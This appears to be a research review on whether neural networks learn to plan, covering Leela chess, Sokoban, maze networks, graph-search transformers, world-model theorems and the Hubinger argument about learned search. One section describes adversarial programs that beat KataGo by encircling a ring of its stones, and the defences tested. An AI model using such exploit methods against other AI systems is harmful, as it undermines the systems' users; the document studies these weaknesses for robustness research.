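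These early answers are meaningful, because play gets stronger from earlier to later layers. When each version played its highest-rated move in a tournament, its estimated Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2,268. Layer numbers start from zero, so layer 13 is the second to last.

One example uses the same tactic as the g6 puzzle with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6. Before the first layer, queen moves of all kinds rank highest, and in the early layers captures do. At layers 9 and 10 the top move is a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it is an immediate rook move to h6. The knight sacrifice leads with 49% at layer 13 and finishes with 88%. Several plausible but losing moves therefore rank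 first before the correct one does.

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some layer but not at the final one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They applied filters like those of Jenner's group and also required that the network find the rest of the winning line once it was given the earlier moves. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar filters, so forgetting is common in difficult tactical positions.

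For example, in one puzzle White can win by capturing on c8 with the queen, a sacrifice that forces checkmate on Black's back row. This capture has a probability of 62% after layer 12 and 54% after layer 13. In the final output it drops to 29%, while a losing capture on a7 has 64%.

The forgotten puzzles often involve a sacrifice. In a general sample of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones do, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Among the 8,648, the share is 87.3%. The correct move gives check in 76.9% of these puzzles, but in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice after the last round of attention, so the last feed-forward step displaces it.

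### Did look-ahead fail?

A breakdown in look-ahead doesn't seem to explain most of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the Jenner group's experiments on these puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle layers. Setting the single weight in the layer-12 head to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. By the researchers' patching criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

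The presence of look-ahead doesn't prove that it produced the correct answer. In the queen sacrifice, the capture on c8 already had a probability of 35% after the first layer, when the network favours captures in general. The researchers therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, and cut the link in the layer-12 head. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a comparable control. These are minimum estimates, since the information may also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore supported the correct answer in a substantial share of these puzzles, but it remains unclear how often the correct move led for shallower reasons.

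Besides its move probabilities, Leela has a value head, an output that estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This comparison requires playing each move on the board and running the network again. At the puzzle position itself, the value head rates a loss as more likely than a win (36.3% against 21.6%). After the correct move, its average estimate of winning rises to 75.6%. Neither output indicates the win at the puzzle position, so the 97.0% figure doesn't show that one part of the network had already found the answer and another part failed to use it.

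### A preference for safe play

The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they borrowed formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which score features of a position such as the safety of each king and the threats each side faces. If c(s) is a feature's score in the current position s, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to the move, the layer's preference for the feature is

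Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

This is how much the feature would change on average if one picked moves according to that layer's probabilities. The early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent or expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they used positions from ordinary play to find the direction in the activations that increases each preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Reducing the preference for guarding against the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, and the network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Its solve rate on the general sample rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

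This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but it doesn't show that the edit only restores solutions the network had already found. The edit is large, about half the length of a typical activation vector at that layer. In the general sample it fixed 62.4% of forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier winning choice to restore. Part of the gain probably comes from a general push towards attacking moves, which are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. The researchers also haven't worked out how the last layer implements the preference, and they ran their causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in all six Leela networks they examined.

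Leela most likely fails the forgotten puzzles because it learned a correction that is usually right but is wrong in these rare positions. The last layer improves play overall, raising the rating from 1,670 to 2,268. Leela is trained to match the results of an explicit search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the correct move. Training would therefore have favoured the right move if such positions had come up, but they probably never did.

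A researcher who found the winning line inside Leela and predicted its move from that would therefore be wrong in thousands of these positions. A wrong move also does not show that the network failed to find the right one. To predict behaviour, researchers need to know what else influences the output and which influence prevails when they conflict. The Sokoban studies come closer to this, because editing the stored plan often made the player carry out a different, specified plan. Jenner told Filan that his group had no such result for Leela. They could make it abandon its best move but had not used their probe to steer it to another move they chose.

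## Does the planning hold up in conditions unlike training?

A program that searches should be able to handle unfamiliar problems. Minimax, the classic search procedure for two-player games, looks ahead through each legal move, the opponent's possible replies and the moves that follow, then works back from the outcomes to choose the move with the best worst case. It works the same way whether or not the position is familiar. As Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár point out in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), an explicit procedure of this kind guarantees good moves in any number of new positions built from the same rules, a guarantee that memorised responses lack.

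The strongest evidence against search would be a network that solves hard problems of a familiar kind but fails easy ones of an unfamiliar kind. Still, neither success nor failure in new conditions is conclusive. A network that searches may fail because something it learned, such as its transition model or its way of evaluating positions, doesn't work outside training, even if the search procedure is sound. Success may also come from heuristics that happen to suit the new conditions.

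### Larger Sokoban boards

The Sokoban network cannot play on a larger board without modification. Its convolutional layers would work on a grid of any size, but the fully connected network that chooses the move only has inputs for a ten-by-ten board. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this last part with a much simpler method. They trained probes to predict the player's next move from the activations at each square, then combined the predictions into one choice using a formula with only seven adjustable numbers. They fitted these numbers on 3,000 levels of ordinary size to match the choices of the part they had removed, and the replacement did so with 77.9% accuracy on medium levels.

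They then tested the altered network on a public collection of levels, allowing up to 1,000 steps for the large ones. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within ten by ten squares (45%), 38 of the 203 that are larger in one dimension (19%), and 64 of the 484 that are larger in both (13%). The two largest levels it solved have 378 squares each, nearly four times as many as a training board.

The drop from 45% to 13% probably overstates the effect of size, since the larger levels are likely to be harder in other ways too. Success depended heavily on difficulty. In one of the easier sets, the network solved 14 of the 19 levels that were larger in both dimensions, but it solved none of the 50 levels in the set called "Sokoban". Extra computing time helped less than one would expect of a search. In most sets, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat, and further steps did not help. The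 network needed 128 steps to solve one level, but it solved another with up to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more.

A series of zig-zag levels tests the effect of size more cleanly. The player has to push boxes through a row of connected lanes to targets on the far side, and larger levels have more and longer lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. This seems to be evidence against search, because the longer route requires little more than repeating the same steps.

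The 2025 paper explains the failure. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, so that on a large board the plan cannot extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. A simplified calculation shows why distance matters so much. If each extension passes on a fraction g of the path's strength, the strength after n squares is

s_n = gⁿ

If g were 0.9, for example, 21% of the strength would remain after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40. The training boards were small, so sustaining such long paths would not have improved the network's performance in training.

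The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's state by a constant, a method they call weight steering. In the example, a factor of 1.2 would raise g to 1.08, and the path would no longer fade. With this factor, the real network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. Steering also let it solve a 40-by-40 version of the level designed to study backtracking, which the unaltered network solves at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but 1.2 is more likely to be right, because the appendix gives that figure and shows that at 1.4 the plan for such a level gets stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere change erratically. Even a steered network fails on much larger levels, where the paths fade again.

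### How much of this did the network do?

The two alterations contributed unequally to the result. The new output stage let the network act on its plan, but the original layers still computed that plan, with unchanged weights and no training on larger boards. Those layers are therefore mostly responsible for solving the 64 larger levels. The new output stage is cruder than the original and may even have caused the network to fail some levels.

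Weight steering changed the planning itself, and without it the network's planning range would have stayed short. The researchers worked out why the plan failed, chose which kernels to strengthen, and found that other choices, such as scaling every weight, worked less well. They report the benefit only for the zig-zag and backtracking levels. The result is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, since their diagnosis led to a repair. It also suggests that the network learned a local step that is right for a board of any size, but with a strength suited to the boards it trained on.

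### Larger mazes and mazes with loops

Work on mazes separates size from structure more clearly. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two networks that earlier researchers had trained on 50,000 mazes of nine by nine squares. Each network receives a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the route. Because they don't make moves, neither is strictly a narrow planner. But like the Sokoban network, they apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can use more computation on a larger maze.

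Both networks could solve mazes much larger than the ones they were trained on. After 3,000 repetitions, one of them, DT-Net, solved every test maze at sizes up to 99 by 99, which has 121 times the area of a training maze. The other, PI-Net, was nearly perfect on smaller mazes, but its performance declined beyond 59 by 59.

The training mazes also shared two features unrelated to size. The starting square always had a single exit, and there were no loops, so only one route led to the target. When the researchers allowed starting squares with several exits, accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. When they added loops, the accuracy of both networks fell rapidly, and running DT-Net for more than 30 repetitions did not help.

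DT-Net's errors suggest that it had learned something like a simple method for solving mazes, which is to fill in every dead end, then any new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. This method works on a maze of any size but fails if there are loops, because a loop has no dead end to start from. Knutson and colleagues ran it on 143,000 mazes, and DT-Net's output agreed with it in 98.8% of cases, including many where both were wrong. The match is only approximate, because filling dead ends does solve mazes whose starting square has several exits.

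DT-Net seems to have learned something close to a real algorithm rather than merely memorised answers, but the algorithm is correct only for the type of maze in its training data, so it fails on mazes with loops. Excellent performance on larger problems can hide this kind of limit, since filling dead ends and a more general method of finding routes would both solve the training mazes and larger ones of the same type.

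The researchers also trained new networks on mazes with loops, which they created by giving each wall a small chance of being removed. With a chance of 1%, about one in seven nine-by-nine mazes contains a loop, and this was enough to raise accuracy sharply across their range of tests. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

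### Chess positions that never occurred in training

Mészáros and colleagues made a similar change of structure in chess. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves in about 525 million positions. They had removed from this data every position where a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions are legal, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece.

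The network had learned fairly general rules for how the pieces move. In positions of these two types, over 97% of its moves were legal, although the set-up didn't force it to choose legal moves. It fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. The difference was larger in positions from ordinary play, where it agreed with Stockfish's first choice in about 30% of the unfamiliar positions and 56.3% of the familiar ones.

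The researchers also composed extreme positions in which White has two to four rooks and between three and fifteen knights. In these positions, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among its top ten. Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure here, since a player with so many extra pieces probably has many ways to win, but the low figures suggest that knowing the legal moves did not help the network much in choosing good ones.

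Whole games of Chess960 allow a direct comparison with explicit search. This variant shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but keeps almost all the other rules. The researchers entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it finished third of six, well ahead of the two weakest versions. In Chess960 it finished fifth, slightly behind a version it had beaten comfortably in standard chess. On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its ratings in the two forms were almost equal (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffle handicaps both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

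These experiments test how well the network plays but do not show whether it looks ahead. The researchers did not examine its internal workings, and a network trained to copy Stockfish's moves may not have learned how Stockfish finds them.

### An unfamiliar opponent

In a two-player game, the conditions include the opponent. The best evidence on this comes from Go, where players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search that applies the rules exactly. It is not a narrow planner, because the search runs outside the network, but it does show whether real search protects a program against conditions unlike its training.

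In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting it form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then encircling the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and loses it. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several leading programs.

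*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had been starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training an adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that earlier programs used. All three defended programs won almost every game against the original adversary, so the researchers trained new adversaries against them. The table gives the new adversaries' results, with search measured in visits, the steps of the tree search.

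| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row describes a different adversary. All except the first won by a variation on the ring, and the variations look much alike to human players. The first adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

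More search helped but did not remove the weakness. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But other adversaries still won often at 65,536 visits, and the original adversary could beat an undefended KataGo that used up to ten million. KataGo's search can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it depends on its network to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions where it stops. Since the search applies the rules correctly, the weakness probably lies in what the network learned. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent that plays as it does.

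The adversaries were built to find a weakness, so games against them measure KataGo's worst-case play. In ordinary games, KataGo is still far stronger than people. The tests cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024, and later ones might perform differently. No defence published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have withstood newly trained adversaries.

### Altered rules

Planning holds up best when the size of the problem changes, although the Sokoban network's range stays limited unless someone adjusts its weights. When the structure changes, planning holds up only if the learned method suits the new structure. A hostile opponent can defeat even an explicit search. The rules stayed essentially the same in all these cases. A change of rules is closest to what an open-ended agent faces, but there is very little evidence about whether planning holds up under one.

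The most relevant test uses Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture every white piece. Mészáros and colleagues ran their transformer on Horde without further training. It still made legal moves about 96% of the time, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a chess engine that supports variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. On Lichess, it was rated above 8.4% of Horde players and 48.5% of standard chess players.

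The researchers find it surprising that the network could win as Black even though checkmate, its usual objective, was impossible. A simpler explanation than a new plan is that capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so the network's existing tendency to capture also worked for the new objective. The network's input describes the position but not the rules, so the network had no direct way to detect that the objective had changed.

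Explicit search doesn't adapt to new rules by itself either. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, because it is written for games in which both sides try to give checkmate. A programmer can keep the search procedure but has to supply the new rules and objective. In a narrow planner, that information is spread through the weights. The Sokoban network's kernels encode what a push does to a box, and some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of particular pieces. If the player could also pull boxes, or if bishops moved differently, those parts would presumably keep representing the old rules until further training changed them.

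Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which they changed a game's rules and then checked whether a planning mechanism they had already identified still worked. The Horde result doesn't answer this question, because nobody has shown that the transformer plans. Success on larger boards doesn't answer it either, because a larger board requires more of the same computation rather than the different computation a new rule requires.

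## Does a more varied world favour learned planning?

Without an experiment on changed rules, the main reason to expect learned planning in open-ended agents is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that varied tasks make training more likely to produce a system that searches. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules for perfect play, so training need not produce anything more elaborate. In a world where most situations are new, learned rules often don't fit, which gives search the advantage. If this argument is right, results from Sokoban and chess may understate how much agents with broader training plan.

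### One training budget for many situations

The argument rests on a simple model that measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to its number of steps, and the world contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training spends its bits on tuning the network's responses, it has to divide them among the situations. It can instead spend f(x) bits on making the network able to do x bits of search whenever it acts, and the network can apply all x bits to whatever situation comes up. Each situation then receives a total of

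(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

An extra bit of search takes about f′(x) bits of training. Those bits would add f′(x)/N bits to each situation if they were used for tuning instead, so more search is worthwhile until f′(x) reaches N. If each further bit of search is harder to learn than the last, and f does not depend on N, the best x rises with N.

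The paper gives no worked numbers, so the ones in the table are only illustrative. Both cases start from P = 10,000. In the first, f(x) = x² however many situations there are. In the second, f(x) = 0.05·N·x², so learning to search takes more resources as the world becomes more varied.

| Cost of learning to search | Situations (N) | Search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total | Search as share of total |
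|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 2% |
| x² | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% |
| x² | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.05·N·x² | 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 2% |
| 0.05·N·x² | 100 | 10 | 95 | 105 | 10% |
| 0.05·N·x² | 200 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 18% |

In the first case the best x is N/2 until the budget runs out at N = 200, where all the optimization happens at run time. In the second, N cancels out of the trade-off. The total becomes P/N − 0.05x² + x, which is largest at x = 10 for any N up to 2,000. (At that point ten bits of search use up the whole budget, and in a still more varied world training could not afford even ten.)

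Search makes up a growing share of the total in both cases, because training can do less tuning for each situation. But in the second case the network searches no more than before and has worse heuristics, so a researcher who compared a network trained on 20 situations with one trained on 200 would find the same amount of search in each. Other cases fall in between. For example, if the cost grows with the square root of N, the best x does too, so four times the variety doubles the amount of search.

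### Does search cost more in a varied world?

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly assume something like the first case. They reason that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, although they accept that the difficulty of learning it will depend to some extent on N.

Critics doubt this because efficient search depends on the structure of the problem. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops but very hard in general. A search also needs information about which actions are available, what each would lead to and how good that result would be. If each kind of situation needs its own version of this information, the amount needed grows with N.

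A game with fixed rules largely avoids the problem. Because the Sokoban network applies the same kernels everywhere on the board, hundreds of thousands of new layouts need not make search any harder to learn. An agent that both writes software and negotiates contracts does face the problem, because a model of how a program responds to an edit is little help in predicting how a supplier will respond to an offer. Learned planning in Sokoban therefore supports the theory only where the theory's main assumption is easy to meet.

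The critics' point is weaker for an agent that pursues many goals in the same world. Shortcuts that speed up a search often depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person can start planning almost anything, from a shopping trip to a holiday, by looking for a gap in the calendar. An agent can also find such shortcuts by general methods, such as first solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to which turn to try. More varied goals may therefore add little to the computation that search requires, while more varied environments could add a lot.

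Nobody seems to have measured this for open-ended tasks. The nearest evidence concerns in-context learning, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input. Such a network can memorise the tasks it trained on or learn a general method for inferring new ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that memorisation slows as the number of training tasks grows, while the general method takes about the same time to form regardless of that number. This is how f would behave in the first case, although inferring a task differs from searching for a plan.

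Variety can mean the number of training tasks or how widely they are spread, and *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the two. Its tasks correspond to directions on a sphere, and the networks trained on directions within a certain angle of one pole. They could handle tasks near the opposite pole only once that angle reached about 120 degrees. The effect of variety also may not last. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks that had learned the general method kept moving towards the memorised solution when training continued for a long time.

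### Short programs and fast programs

Varied tasks might also favour search because search is compact. A list of every turn in a long, complicated maze would take up a lot of space, while a general procedure for solving mazes is short. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a training process with a strong preference for short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. They expect this effect to be greatest in tasks like chess, where one strategy works across positions that differ in their details.

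The usual objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, selects for good results from a fixed amount of computation, not for the shortest program. For example, a very short program could sort a pack of cards by shuffling it repeatedly until it happened to be in order, but it would practically never finish. Search is also short to describe and slow to run, and a network that uses its limited computation on search has less left for everything else. On this view, training will usually produce a large collection of heuristics, and search would appear mainly in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

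Some tasks do require search. In one hypothetical game, two players start from a random string of letters and take turns adding an A or a B, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. The first player wins if, after ten turns, the string in binary form begins with a 1. The scrambling has no pattern that a network could practically learn, so the only way to find a good move is to work through the possible continuations. Most real tasks are much more regular, and critics think a large enough set of heuristics could perform well on them without search.

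Defenders of the compression argument reply that a good planner splits a problem into smaller ones instead of listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A network that can reuse one procedure for many such subproblems needs fewer parameters than one with a separate method for each. One critic who had raised the original objection accepted much of this reply, but noted that a recurrent network, which runs the same layers repeatedly, can reuse a procedure more easily than a transformer can. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it may suit search better than the transformers behind most language models.

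Hubinger and colleagues discuss several of these influences. Pressure to answer quickly should favour heuristics learned in advance during training. Memory should favour search, because a system that can save intermediate results doesn't have to finish its computation before each output. In the Sokoban experiments, two-layer networks solved far more levels when they could carry their state from one move to the next, which fits the prediction about memory.

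A network also has to be able to learn a search procedure through small improvements. Gradient descent may never find a procedure that helps only when most of its parts are in place, however well the finished version would perform. The Sokoban network's method may have been unusually easy to learn, because a kernel that extends a path by one square is already useful, and each improvement extends the path a little further. An agent that needs a model of its options, a way to evaluate results and a way to compare plans before it gains anything would be much harder to train this way.

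Evolution is the paper's main example of variety leading to search. Plants respond to a highly varied world with fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, whereas people can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met. But evolution has to encode the brain's design in a limited amount of DNA, which favours compact methods. As the paper points out, gradient descent sets each parameter directly and has no such bottleneck. This difference weakens the example as evidence about neural networks.

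The need to predict people, which is absent in Sokoban, may also push open-ended agents towards learned planning. People often search for ways to reach their goals, and a system that can model this search might reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions. This idea was proposed as a possibility, without an experiment to support it.

They also guessed that a network trained to play chess well without an external search would have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's policy network only partly supports this guess, because it looks ahead but nobody has shown that its look-ahead amounts to a tree search.

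### Can transformers learn to search?

Experiments on graphs test some of these ideas directly. A graph is a set of points with links between them, and many reasoning problems amount to finding a path through one. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links and no loops. Each network received a list of links in random order, a starting point and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

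Their generator could produce practically unlimited numbers of different graphs, but this kind of variety was not enough. In graphs with randomly placed links, the network usually needed to look only one or two steps ahead to choose correctly. A network trained on 883 million such examples did badly when the choice depended on more distant points. The researchers then designed graphs in which shortcuts didn't work and the number of steps the network had to look ahead varied evenly. A network trained on these was almost perfect on all their tests. In terms of the earlier model, few of the random graphs needed a different policy, because the same shortcuts worked for most of them.

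Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful networks found paths. For each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so if point 3 is reachable from point 1 and point 5 from point 3, the network records that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can in principle double with every layer, but the networks did not always merge the largest sets available. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

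The approach became much harder to learn as the maximum graph size increased, and the fraction of successful training runs for an eight-layer network fell almost to zero. Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, a network's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to learn the task. Letting the network search one step at a time reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled with larger graphs, and more parameters again did not help. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* leaves open whether much larger networks, or training that starts with easy examples, would do better.

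A later study, *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), found that scale does help on some graphs. The network had to learn a single graph during training and then say whether a path connects two of its points. Larger networks generalized better if the graph was a grid whose links all run, say, rightwards or upwards, but there was no comparable improvement if it consisted of many separate chains. The grid result is limited evidence that scale produces search, because a network can answer the grid questions without following any path, by learning each point's coordinates and checking that the second point is neither to the left of the first nor below it.

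Two mathematical results from 2026 show that suitable training can produce a search procedure. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that moves through a branching tree it cannot see as a whole and receives a reward only if it reaches a hidden goal at the end of one branch. They proved that a simplified transformer learns depth-first search from this reward alone, which means it follows one branch to its end, goes back if that fails, and tries the next. One attention head records which branches the agent has tried at the current point, and another detects failure and triggers the return. After training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, the agent also succeeds on deeper trees.

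In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) gave computer-checked proofs of a similar result for graphs that can contain loops. Their two-layer transformer learns from written-out examples of depth-first search and then generalises to every graph with the same number of points. All the training examples use a single graph shape with the labels shuffled, which makes memorising labels useless. That shape includes both the forward and the backward moves that the network has to learn. Relabelled copies of one well-chosen graph can therefore be enough to teach search, whereas hundreds of millions of different random graphs were not enough in experiments by Saparov and colleagues.

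The proofs show what is possible under favourable conditions. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer in advance, train only part of the second, and use examples that demonstrate every step. Yang and colleagues need no demonstrations, but their environment ends the attempt as soon as the agent repeats an action at the same point, which gives strong feedback against a common mistake. Neither result shows that ordinary training on varied tasks would lead to search.

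These systems also search differently from a narrow planner. The tree agent explores by moving, and can always step back from a dead end. The graph network writes each step of its search into its own input. A Sokoban player can't try a push and take it back, so its network has to compare routes internally before it moves. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer can also look ahead internally. With k layers (at least three), it can check for a goal up to 1 + 2^(k−3) steps away before each move, so ten layers would be enough for 129 steps. Limited depth is therefore less of an obstacle in principle than it might seem, but they constructed this network by hand and did not show that training would find it.

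### Does a general agent need a world model?

A theorem about agents with many goals comes closer to the open-ended case. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain a transition model, which they call a world model. The result doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned.

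The theorem considers goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability q, an observer can recover an estimate q̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|q̂ − q| ≤ √(2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

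For example, if q = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.11 of the true probability for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and within 0.05 for one that can handle 201 steps. At two steps the bound is 0.75, which rules out no estimate. However, a second theorem in the paper shows that agents that care only about the immediate result of an action need no world model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it reliably picks the option more likely to succeed, we can infer something from its choice about how likely a repair is to work. With enough such choices, we can determine the probabilities closely. The researchers tried a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to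 handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

An agent can have a world model in this sense without searching with it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every situation would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from its entries, but using the table would only involve looking things up. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. No real network could store such a table for a complicated world. A network that had to cover so many goals might save space by computing its answers from a transition model, but this is the compression argument again, with the same uncertainties.

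The theorem also concerns variety in the agent's goals, while the environment and its rules stay the same. The researchers note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. Narrow planners fall outside the theorem because they have only one goal, so the partial transition models inside them are not examples of it.

Some of its other assumptions are hard to satisfy outside a laboratory. The original proof requires a finite, fully observable environment and an agent that never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information. It also covers agents that act partly at random, although an observer can recover only a less accurate model from them. The original theorem also requires that the agent can reach any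 state from any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Even a single Sokoban level breaks this condition, because the player cannot move a box out of a corner.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce an agent general enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. In a game with a few fixed rules, that model is small, and training can supply endless correct examples of how the game works. In much of the open world, an accurate model may be unattainable, and an agent would have to keep learning as it acts.

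## What do fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a single reward contribute?

Sokoban and chess have three things that most real tasks lack: rules that never change, unlimited practice in an exact simulator, and a single measure of success. The Sokoban network had to learn the rules for itself, as an open-ended agent does. But the rules were the same during and after training, so training could store them in the network's weights.

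### Fixed rules

Sokoban's rules are unusually easy to store. A push affects only three squares in a row and works the same way everywhere on the board. The network's kernels suit this well because they use the same nine weights at every square to connect one channel to another. A layer that connected every square of one channel to every square of another would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights, and would have to learn the effect of a push separately at each square.

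Chess moves are less local, since a bishop can cross the whole board. But a bishop moves the same way in every game, so the attention heads in Leela that follow its moves can be permanent too. Both networks also have a fixed list of possible actions, so neither has to discover new ones.

An open-ended agent often has to learn what its actions do while it is already working. For example, a software agent at a new company may find a command that publishes code but not know that it also emails every customer. The agent has to find this out from the documentation or from a few trials, some of which it can't undo.

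The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this ability. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives neither instructions nor an objective, and has to discover what its few available actions do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as the abilities that players need. A trained narrow planner needs only planning when it plays, because its training has already covered the other three.

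When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, although people had solved all 135 environments without instructions. The Decoder, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, explains that the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

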